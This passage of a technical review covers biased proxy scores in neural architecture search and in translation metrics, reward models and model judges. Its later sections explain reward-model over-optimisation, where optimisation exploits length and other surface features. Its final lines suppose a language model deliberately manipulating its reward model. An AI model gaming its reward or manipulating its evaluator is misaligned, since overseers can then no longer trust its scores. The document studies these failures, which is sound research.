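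Researchers can choose β without measuring any network's accuracy, but the choice requires judgement. Bhardwaj and colleagues look at the designs a search produces and raise β until networks of intermediate depth appear. They used β = 1 for classification and object detection and β = 2 for Cityscapes. This procedure assumes that the best depth lies in the middle of the allowed range.

The correction also applies only when a network repeats one type of block. In a search across different types of network, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that one type often needed nearly half as many layers as another to reach a similar ZiCo score. They argue that applying the same penalty to both would be unfair to the shallower type. Uncorrected ZiCo did well in that search, finding a Cityscapes network that scored 80.7% and was nearly as fast as FFNet, which scored 79.7%.

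### Dividing out a bias

Krishnakumar and colleagues tried a more general correction. If f(a) is a network's score and b(a) is a visible property that the score favours too much, the corrected score is

f′(a) = f(a) / (b(a) + C).

The constant C sets the strength of the correction. For example, suppose one cell has a score of 10 and six connections, and another has a score of 6 and three connections. With C = 0, their corrected scores are 1.67 and 2.00, so their order is reversed. With C = 100, the corrected scores are 0.094 and 0.058, so the original order is restored.

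Krishnakumar and colleagues chose C in three ways: to make the score's correlation with the property zero, to make that correlation equal to accuracy's correlation with the property, or to maximise the score's correlation with accuracy. All the correlations below are linear.

| Score and benchmark | Property | Correlation with property | Correlation with accuracy | After removing the bias | After matching accuracy's bias | Best possible C |
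|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynFlow, NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | cell size | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| SynFlow, NAS-Bench-201, reduced ImageNet | cell size | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Weight norm, NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | convolutions over pooling | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| NASWOT, NAS-Bench-301 | convolutions over pooling | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
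| FLOPs, NAS-Bench-301 | skip connections | -0.35 | 0.43 | 0.06 | -0.05 | 0.43 |

SynFlow keeps a correlation of 0.64 on CIFAR-100 after its correlation with cell size is removed, so cell size explains little of its success there. The corrected score could still follow parameter count, another measure of size, because cell size and parameter count have a correlation of only 0.29 on this benchmark.

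NASWOT's fall from 0.49 to 0.03 looks like proof that it depends entirely on the surplus of convolutions over pooling, but the division itself may cause part of the fall. The surplus can be negative, so b(a) + C may come close to zero for some networks and distort their scores. Adding a constant to every NASWOT score would also change the corrected ranking, even though it leaves the original ranking alone. Partial correlation avoids both problems. With the published figures, including accuracy's correlation of 0.45 with the surplus, it gives

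(0.49 − 0.78 × 0.45) / √((1 − 0.78²)(1 − 0.45²)) ≈ 0.25.

Holding parameter count constant instead gives about 0.16. Much of NASWOT's correlation on NAS-Bench-301 thus comes from these properties, but probably not all of it. The same calculation for SynFlow on CIFAR-100 gives 0.62, close to the 0.64 in the table.

Division did little to repair the score. Even the best possible C, which one can find only by using accuracies, raised the correlation in only two of the five cases, and by at most 0.03. Matching accuracy's bias also requires some knowledge of accuracy. One can remove the bias completely without that knowledge, but doing so lowered the correlation every time, because accuracy itself depends on these properties to some extent.

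### Voting and fitted combinations

Since different scores favour different properties, combining them might cancel some of their errors. Suppose three scores each order 80% of pairs correctly and their errors are independent. A majority vote would then order 89.6% of pairs correctly (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If all three scores misorder the same pairs, the vote is still correct for only 80%.

In practice, the scores' errors overlap. Ning and colleagues combined the three best training-free scores by vote on each pair of networks, and this did no better than the best of the three alone. Touayouch and colleagues multiplied each network's ranks under all 13 of their scores, and the 200 networks with the best products contained none of the true top 100 on CIFAR-10. They had found 22 using SynFlow alone, but found none when they added its ranks to those from jacob_cov and SNIP. Some of the 13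 scores are nearly identical. FLOPs and parameter count have a rank correlation of 0.996 on this benchmark, so including both counts size twice.

A fitted model can learn how much weight to give each score. Krishnakumar and colleagues fitted a set of decision trees to 100 trained networks. When the trees received only a description of each design, their predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.640 with accuracy on CIFAR-100. Adding the 13 scores raised the correlation to 0.908, and the scores alone did almost as well.

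Their analysis of pairs of scores suggests why fitting helps. The most informative pair was SynFlow and plain, a gradient score whose correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 0.16 in the tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues. A vote would give plain as much influence as SynFlow, while a fitted model can limit plain's influence to cases where it corrects SynFlow's errors.

### AZ-NAS, LIBRA-NAS and ZAPS

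AZ-NAS needs no accuracies. It ranks networks on expressivity (how varied their responses are), progressivity (how this changes with depth), trainability and complexity, then combines the ranks so that a very poor rank on any of the four counts heavily, as multiplying them would. For example, a network that beats 90% of the others on three measures but only 10% on the fourth gets 0.9³ × 0.1 ≈ 0.07, while a network at 70% on all four has the same average but gets 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. This discourages a search from pushing one measure to an extreme. Týbl and Neumann point out the drawback that a new design has no rank until the whole group is ranked again.

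*L-SWAG* (Casarin, Escalera and Lanz, 2025) also questions the evidence for AZ-NAS on vision transformers. The AZ-NAS paper tested the method on them by running a search, but every network in that search space comes within two percentage points of the best, so random search does well too.

Casarin and colleagues propose LIBRA-NAS, which chooses three scores for each benchmark. The first is the score that correlates best with accuracy, and the second adds the most information about accuracy to the first. The third has the bias closest to that of accuracy, so LIBRA-NAS matches biases instead of removing them. All three steps use validation accuracies from trained networks, but once the scores are chosen, scoring further networks requires no training.

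ZAPS, which Touayouch and colleagues published in September 2026, combines scores with real training results during the search:

1. It goes through the 13 scores from the most to the least correlated with accuracy. It accepts a score only if its correlation with every score already accepted is below 0.85, and stops at six. On CIFAR-10, this keeps parameter count and rejects FLOPs.
2. It trains 50 networks, half from the region that these scores favour and half from the whole space.
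3. It chooses the scores again, now using only the accuracies of the networks trained so far.
4. It fits three models that predict accuracy from the scores and the design. It then trains the networks with the highest value of predicted accuracy plus half the disagreement between the models, so uncertain candidates get some preference.
5. It repeats the last two steps once, for a total of 200 trained networks.

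On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, those 200 networks included an average of 52.3 of the 100 most accurate ones, compared with 35.4 for TPE, the best competing search. With CIFAR-100, the averages were 65.8 and 50.5. Removing the training-free scores from the models' inputs lowered the CIFAR-10 average to 31.1, while removing the description of the design lowered it only to 47.8. The scores were therefore the more useful input, even though some of them are useless for finding top networks on their own.

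The first step uses accuracies from the entire space, which a real user would not have. Touayouch and colleagues tested how much this matters by choosing the scores on CIFAR-10 and running the search on other datasets. ZAPS then found 62.0 of the top 100 networks on CIFAR-100 instead of 65.8, and 27.5 instead of 26.4 on the reduced ImageNet, so the advantage from those extra accuracies is small. ZAPS is better at finding many excellent networks than at finding the single best one. On CIFAR-10, the difference between its best network and that of BANANAS, an older method that learns from designs alone, was not statistically significant.

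### Correcting a ranking with brief training

CoRA-NAS, a method by Yang, Wang and colleagues, avoids full training. Its first stage uses five scores: parameter count, SynFlow, jacob_cov, and the expressivity and trainability measures from AZ-NAS. Before combining them, the method compares each score's ranking with the average ranking of the other four and drops the score if the correlation is below -0.3. It dropped a score only on NAS-Bench-101, where the correlation for jacob_cov was -0.41. Dropping jacob_cov raised the combined score's correlation with accuracy from 0.628 to 0.664.

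CoRA-NAS then multiplies the ranks, and the product correlates with accuracy at 0.927 on NAS-Bench-201. The failed combination of all 13 scores also multiplied ranks, so the result depends heavily on which scores are included.

The second stage corrects this ranking:

1. Take about 6.4% of the networks, spread evenly over the ranking, and train each for about 15% of the normal schedule.
2. Extrapolate each network's accuracy curve to the end of training and rank the networks by the result.
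3. Subtract each network's position in the first ranking from its position in the new one. A network that moves from the 40th percentile to the 70th has a difference of +0.30.
4. Fit decision trees that predict this difference from the design and the cheap scores, and apply them to every network in the space.
5. Add half of the predicted difference to the first position. The network in the example moves to 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55.
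6. Mix 70% of this value with 30% of the average for networks that differ by one operation. If that average is 0.65, the final value is 0.58.

The brief training takes about 1% of the computation needed to train every network fully, which on NAS-Bench-201 equals 150 full training runs. The table shows Spearman correlations with accuracy in four search spaces.

| Search space | Parameter count | AZ-NAS | LIBRA-NAS | CoRA-NAS, first stage | CoRA-NAS, both stages |
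|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | 0.724 | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.927 | 0.946 |
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.397 | 0.676 | 0.734 | 0.664 | 0.715 |
| TransNAS-Bench-101, cell level | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| NATS-Bench, size version | 0.824 | 0.756 | 0.878 | 0.747 | 0.894 |

Brief training helps most in the last row, where the first stage does worse than parameter count. Combining five scores did not remove this cross-over between spaces that vary size and spaces that vary wiring. The lowest figure in the final column is 0.715, which is higher than the lowest for any other method in the comparison. But the TransNAS-Bench-101 results cover only scene classification, object classification and the jigsaw task. They leave out autoencoding, where parameter count had almost no correlation with performance.

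One control experiment supports the idea that the learning curves provide real information. In the DARTS space, the second stage raised the correlation with predicted accuracy from 0.470 to 0.516. When Yang, Wang and colleagues shuffled the curves so that each was paired with the wrong network, the correlation was 0.465.

A better ranking did not always lead to a better choice. In the size version of NATS-Bench with CIFAR-100, the second stage raised the correlation from 0.564 to 0.824, but a single misleading learning curve caused it to rank first a network with 67.60% accuracy. The first stage's choice reached about 70.1%. Yang, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend briefly training a short list of candidates before choosing one. This gave 70.24% accuracy.

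CoRA-NAS also failed on NAS-Bench-NLP, the table of recurrent language networks. The first stage had a correlation of only 0.27, and the second brought no reliable improvement. Brief training ranks these networks well, but the second stage has to use a description of each network's design to extend those results to untrained networks, and the description used there is a poor predictor of how well a recurrent network will do. The second stage did not help on vision transformers either, because their accuracies differed by only about two points and the early curves could not separate them.

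### Formulas evolved by computer

Researchers can let a program try many formulas and keep those that agree best with known accuracies, instead of designing a score by hand. EZNAS, from 2022, did this with genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines formulas and keeps the best. A formula chosen this way may do well partly because of chance or peculiarities of the benchmark, so the important test is on data not used in the search.

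In August, Lai, Lai and Liu (2026) ran several tests of this kind in *Bi-EZP*. Their method starts from four scores: NASWOT, MeCo, and versions of SNIP and ZiCo that ignore very large and very small gradients. A language model writes short programs that combine the four, and a separate optimiser adjusts the constants in each program. For NAS-Bench-201's cells, the optimiser uses the accuracies of 800 networks, and the accuracies of another 200 determine which programs survive. One run compares 420 programs, with 20 in the first generation and 20 in each of the next 20 generations.

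The best program for CIFAR-10 had a Kendall correlation of 0.826 on the 200 networks used to select it and 0.809 on networks outside that sample. One would expect this small drop if chance had slightly raised the first figure.

Lai and colleagues then froze the winning programs and applied them to other datasets. The average correlation was 0.792 on the dataset used in the evolution and 0.775 on the others. This is encouraging but not a demanding test, because the networks are the same and their true rankings are similar across the three datasets.

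The harder test used five families of networks and applied programs to families they had not been evolved on. The third column of the table gives the lowest and highest correlations on each family for programs evolved on the other four.

| Family | Evolved on the same family | Evolved on another family | EZNAS formula | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 0.621 | 0.528 to 0.627 | 0.560 | 0.493 |
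| ENAS | 0.582 | 0.501 to 0.563 | 0.520 | 0.411 |
| PNAS | 0.551 | 0.479 to 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.387 |
| NASNet | 0.519 | 0.454 to 0.488 | 0.440 | 0.289 |
| Amoeba | 0.511 | 0.429 to 0.479 | 0.450 | 0.241 |

The average fell from 0.557 to 0.515, but every transferred program still beat parameter count. Evolved formulas can therefore carry over to other search spaces, at least related ones. All five families build networks from cells with varied wiring. Trouble seems most likely when a program moves from a space where wiring varies to one where only width varies, a transfer Lai and colleagues don't report. MeCo, one of their four ingredients, ranks networks almost in reverse when only width varies, so a program that rewards a high MeCo value would need its other ingredients to compensate.

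The random variation in these results is also unknown. Running the evolution for 50 generations instead of 20 lowered the correlation on the reduced ImageNet from 0.775 to about 0.751, so differences of 0.02 between programs may mean little.

### Cost, labels and worst results

The repairs differ in how much computation they need and in whether they need labels, meaning the accuracies of fully trained networks. The GPU hours below are calculated from the training times for NAS-Bench-201 networks, on CIFAR-100 for the fitted model and on CIFAR-10 for the others. "Negligible" means the method needs no training beyond what the original scores need. The results are Spearman correlations unless the table names another measure.

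| Repair | Labels needed | Extra cost | Lowest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiCo-BC | none | negligible | 0.79 (size version of NATS-Bench) |
| Complete bias removal | none | negligible | 0.03, linear (NASWOT on NAS-Bench-301) |
| AZ-NAS | none | negligible | 0.61 over four vision spaces |
| LIBRA-NAS | yes, to choose the scores | depends on the labels available | 0.67 over the same spaces |
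| Model fitted to 13 scores | 100 networks | 140 GPU hours | 0.91 (one benchmark) |
| ZAPS | 200 networks | 140 GPU hours | 26 of the top 100 (reduced ImageNet) |
| CoRA-NAS | none, but brief training | 105 GPU hours | 0.72 over four vision spaces, about 0.3 on language networks |
| Bi-EZP | 1,000 networks | 700 GPU hours, once | 0.43, Kendall (transfer to another family) |

The last column doesn't rank the methods fairly, because some had much harder tests than others. ZiCo-BC and the fitted model look good partly because the correlations for each come from a single search space. The column includes a low result for CoRA-NAS on language networks because CoRA-NAS was tested on them.

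For a user with no trained networks, AZ-NAS is a better general guide than parameter count where wiring varies, but parameter count is safer where only width varies. A user who can train a hundred or so networks gets much more from using those runs for ZAPS or CoRA-NAS. In a space the size of DARTS, even 1% of the networks is too many to work with, so the user must first draw a manageable sample. Yang, Wang and colleagues sampled 100,000 designs and used 1.76 GPU days. The selected network had an error of 2.81% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.11% for the network selected with AZ-NAS and 3.09% for a random one.

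The correlations in the table come from networks of mixed sizes, so they don't directly show whether a repaired score can rank networks of equal size. CoRA-NAS very probably can on NAS-Bench-201. Splitting the correlation into parts between and within size groups shows that a score without this ability could reach 0.946 only if at least 89% of the variance in accuracy ranks lay between groups. A straight-line relation with parameter count accounts for about 52%. Some of the ability within groups may be recognising broken cells, which is easier than choosing between two good ones. Týbl and Neumann's search is stronger evidence on choosing between good networks, because it kept candidates close to one size and still found a network 1.9 points more accurate than random search did.

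## The same pattern in scores for translations and language-model answers

Developers of translation systems and chatbots also use easily computed scores, in their case to replace human judgement. Some of these scores depend heavily on one visible property.

### BLEU and outlying translation systems

BLEU, introduced in 2002, scores a system's translation by the share of its words and short word sequences that also occur in a human translation, and lowers the score if the system's translation is too short. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) compared BLEU and several other scores with human ratings from a 2019 translation competition, which typically had 10 to 15 systems per language pair.

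A few systems were far worse than the rest. Mathur and colleagues removed any system whose human rating was unusually far from the median, then recalculated the linear correlation between scores and ratings. For English to German, this removed 2 of 22 systems. Some decline in the correlation is normal when the ratings cover a narrower range, an effect called restriction of range. The last column of the table gives the correlation that this effect alone would produce if the spread of the ratings shrank to 35% of its original value. The 35% figure was fitted to BLEU's decline, so only the other rows can be used to test whether restriction of range explains the declines.

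| Score | What it compares | All 22 systems | Without the 2 outliers | Expected from the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | words with a human translation | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| chrF | characters with a human translation | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| ESIM | meaning with a human translation | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | meaning with the source text | 0.92 | -0.01 | 0.63 |

The narrower range can explain the first three declines, so they aren't evidence that these scores work worse among similar systems. But it can't explain the decline for YiSi-2, whose correlation of 0.92 came almost entirely from giving one very bad system a low score.

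Results for other languages vary. Removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58 for English to Kazakh but hardly changed it for Lithuanian to English. For Gujarati to English, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 because most scores had rated the outlier too highly.

The competition's organisers had found that in 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlations fell towards zero or below when they compared only the top four systems. For German to English, BLEU had a correlation of -1 with the ratings of those four. But Mathur and colleagues found a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth, even though three of them were also in the top four. They conclude that four systems are too few to tell whether scores become less reliable among the best systems.

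Their comparison of 1,362 system pairs is better evidence. When the difference in BLEU was statistically significant but no more than 3 points, people saw no significant difference in quality in more than half of the pairs. Most published improvements at the time were 1 or 2 points. When the difference in BLEU was not significant, people still rated one system as better in half of the pairs. Combining scores would not have helped much, because all five scores shared more than half of each score's errors. Votes among training-free scores failed for the same reason.

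### Answer length in reward models and judges

A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer a single number, r. To train it, researchers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one people prefer. They then adjust the network so that its predicted probability of a preference for answer 1 over answer 2,

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂),

matches the recorded choices. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. A language model can also act as a judge without this training, if its instructions tell it to compare or rate answers. Developers use either kind of score to pick the best of several answers, or to train a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score higher.

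Length is the visible property that researchers have studied most. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded that this kind of training relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. People also prefer longer answers, so a preference for length is not always an error. In the spoken dialogues of *MTalk-Bench* (2025), the length bias was 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for human judges, a difference of only about four points.

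*Patterning in Practice* (2026) retrained a reward model with less weight on training pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and more weight on pairs in which the rejected answer was longer. It tested the retrained model on *RM-Bench* (2024), where the better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs. Accuracy rose by 30 points to 72.0% on hard pairs and fell by 41 points to 46.3% on easy pairs.

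The original model was therefore right on about 87% of easy pairs and 42% of hard ones, the latter worse than chance. Retraining mostly reversed its preference, and the average of the two accuracies fell from about 65% to 59%. The researchers did not tune the weights for this purpose, so a milder correction might do better.

Correcting a score for length, like removing a bias from a training-free score, also removes some information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two such corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer. It also warns that after a correction, optimisation can shift to other features that correlate with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some newer reward models overcorrect and penalise long answers.

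Researchers can also correct the evaluation instead of the reward model. AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model on 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates how the judge's choices depend on the difference in length, then calculates how often the chatbot would win if the lengths were equal. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The corrected win rate still depends somewhat on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the answer length specified in its instructions.

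Some reward models score longer answers higher, but this isn't what makes them accurate. In the moral judgement tests in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), ten extra tokens (words or pieces of words) multiplied the odds of a model choosing an answer by between two and four. Yet accuracy at equal length stayed within three points of the uncorrected figure. *reWordBench* (2025) compared answers picked by a more robust reward model with answers picked by an ordinary one, keeping only pairs whose lengths were within three tokens of each other. The robust model's picks won 58%, 57% and 52% of the comparisons in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% result is indistinguishable from a tie.

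The closest parallel to a score that fails among networks of equal size involves a related property, informativeness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers to questions about images. The judges were right on more than 65% of the original pairs, but always choosing the more informative answer would have been right on 68%. When the researchers balanced the pairs so that this rule would be right only half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

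### Gao and colleagues' experiment on over-optimisation

All the failures above appear in fixed sets of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when someone optimises a reward model's score. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

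They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same. For best-of-n sampling, it equals

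KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d = √KL, the gold scores fitted these two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

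| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted the results with 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the gold score peak higher and at a larger KL. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

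One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small reward model picked "A sponge". With 100 samples, it picked a description of a tornado. The small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to -0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though, and with 30,000 samples the gold score for this one had risen to 0.55.

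Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal one of the four Goodhart mechanisms, because simple random noise would slow the rise in the gold score without reversing it. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so a reward model may keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any in that data. The researchers had observed such very long answers in other experiments.

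### Later work on the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The paper also found that correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length is unlikely to be the only feature behind the downturn.

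Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one in September. Suppose the true scores of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL, the average gain in true score is at most

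σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part that depends on M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. At best, we can learn from the data which relevant answer has the highest value, and the expected maximum of N normal values grows roughly as √(2 log N). Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit.

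Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the two logarithmic fits differed clearly only for the larger reward models. Both imply slowly diminishing returns from more data. On the fitted √(log M) curve, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add only about 30% of what going from 600 to 300,000 did. Both this study and the original used a model in place of people, so neither includes errors in human judgement.

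### Accuracy on preference pairs and results after training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. How well accuracy predicts the result depends on how they use the reward model.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, measured how accurately reward models picked the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, accuracy had a linear correlation of 0.87 with results on seven other tests, where the reward model chose the best of 16 answers. When they used 17 of the reward models to train language models with reinforcement learning, accuracy separated the weakest reward models from the rest, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the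 language model being trained, or had been trained on different prompts. This happened even with some of the most accurate reward models.

Reinforcement learning needs rewards that are far enough apart as well as in the correct order, because it makes an answer more likely according to how far its reward exceeds the average for that prompt. If a language model gives two answers equally often, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.16. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 rank the answers in the same order but have a variance of 0.0001, so the model learns very little from them. A search over network designs doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking.

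Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power -1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. In training, it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first rounds of training, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward.

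Across six reward models on a common scale, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and -0.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers. The negative correlation partly reflects the squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy is not always negatively related to the gain. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer training, when optimising an inaccurate reward can begin to lower the true reward. For best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, which fits the high correlation that Malik and colleagues found there.

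Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They argue that this is partly because some errors do no harm. If two answers score below the language model's average, training makes both less likely, so ranking them in the wrong order hardly matters. Leaving such errors out of the accuracy measure usually improved the correlation, but it remained weak.

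An error in the reward can even help training, because a language model may settle on a mediocre answer if that answer is rewarded correctly and is much more common than the best one. Shang and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could teach the model only the easier one, whereas rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both.

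Smaller studies also cast doubt on accuracy, though the strength of their evidence varies. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges with similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The language model trained with one judge kept improving, while the quality of the model trained with the other collapsed even as its reward rose. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the Spearman correlations between benchmark rankings and results after reinforcement learning were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37. These values are consistent with rankings of only six reward models. With so few models, correlations between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of 0.45, so these results are weak evidence. In *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark built for counselling dialogue predicted best-of-n results slightly better than RewardBench 2 did (0.70 against 0.63), but this calls for the same caution because the comparison apparently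 covered only nine models.

### Reward models in new subject areas

Reward models often lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes one whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers at random. The losses were larger for the models in *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), which score answers about images. Their accuracy averaged 91.4% on familiar kinds of data and 68.1% on new ones. One model was right every time on its own kind of data but only 47.8% of the time on another. The paper attributes much of this to shortcuts that use only the text or only the image, which can distinguish good answers from bad ones in one dataset without doing so in others.

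A reward model can work well on new candidates but fail on new tasks. The one in *Divergent Paths* (October 2026) predicts whether a language model's sequence of actions on a task will succeed. Its accuracy is the chance that it scores a successful attempt above a failed one. On attempts by an unfamiliar language model, this was 0.795 after training on one other model's attempts and 0.835 after training on two, close to the 0.86 for familiar models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the reward model did no better than an untrained version of the same network, however many benchmarks it had been trained on.

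Reward models sometimes transfer to new subjects. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave much better training results than fixed rules on two datasets from other domains. Its task was to decide whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, which probably changes less from subject to subject than judging quality does. Gains are smaller without a reference answer. *RM-OPD* (2026) combines specialist judges from three domains into one, which raised accuracy on ordinary chat only from 59.4% to 61.0%. In one creative-writing test, the combined judge scored 65.0%, while a judge trained on all three domains together scored 67.7%.

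Even among strong models, the best choice depends on the task. Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model with the highest average on RewardBench 2, was right on 77.6% of mathematics questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, was right on 89.8%. Skywork-Reward-V2 was better at telling relevant answers from irrelevant ones, scoring 98.4% to Gemini's 80.5%. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's skill at mathematics depended mostly on the language model it was built from, and that the preference data they tried had no clear effect.

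### Answers that did not exist before the score

When a search picks from a published table of networks, a bad score can do no more harm than selecting the lowest-performing network in the table. A search that generates new designs is also limited, because it has to assemble them from a fixed set of operations.

A language model has no such list. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, but drawing more answers brings in rarer ones, such as the tornado in reply to the riddle. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Each update makes high-scoring answers more common, and the next round starts from the updated model, which can end up producing answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Testing a judge's accuracy on existing answers cannot detect its errors on these new ones, which is one way two judges with similar accuracy can lead to such different results.

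One remedy is to collect new preferences during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated what their curve would imply if developers divided a total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. Every stage covers d/k, so the total is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With k stages, the gold score is higher by βd log k than with a single stage. With β = 0.25 and d = 2, four stages would add about 0.69. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that distances add up, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages. It also assumes that the language model isn't deliberately manipulating its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.
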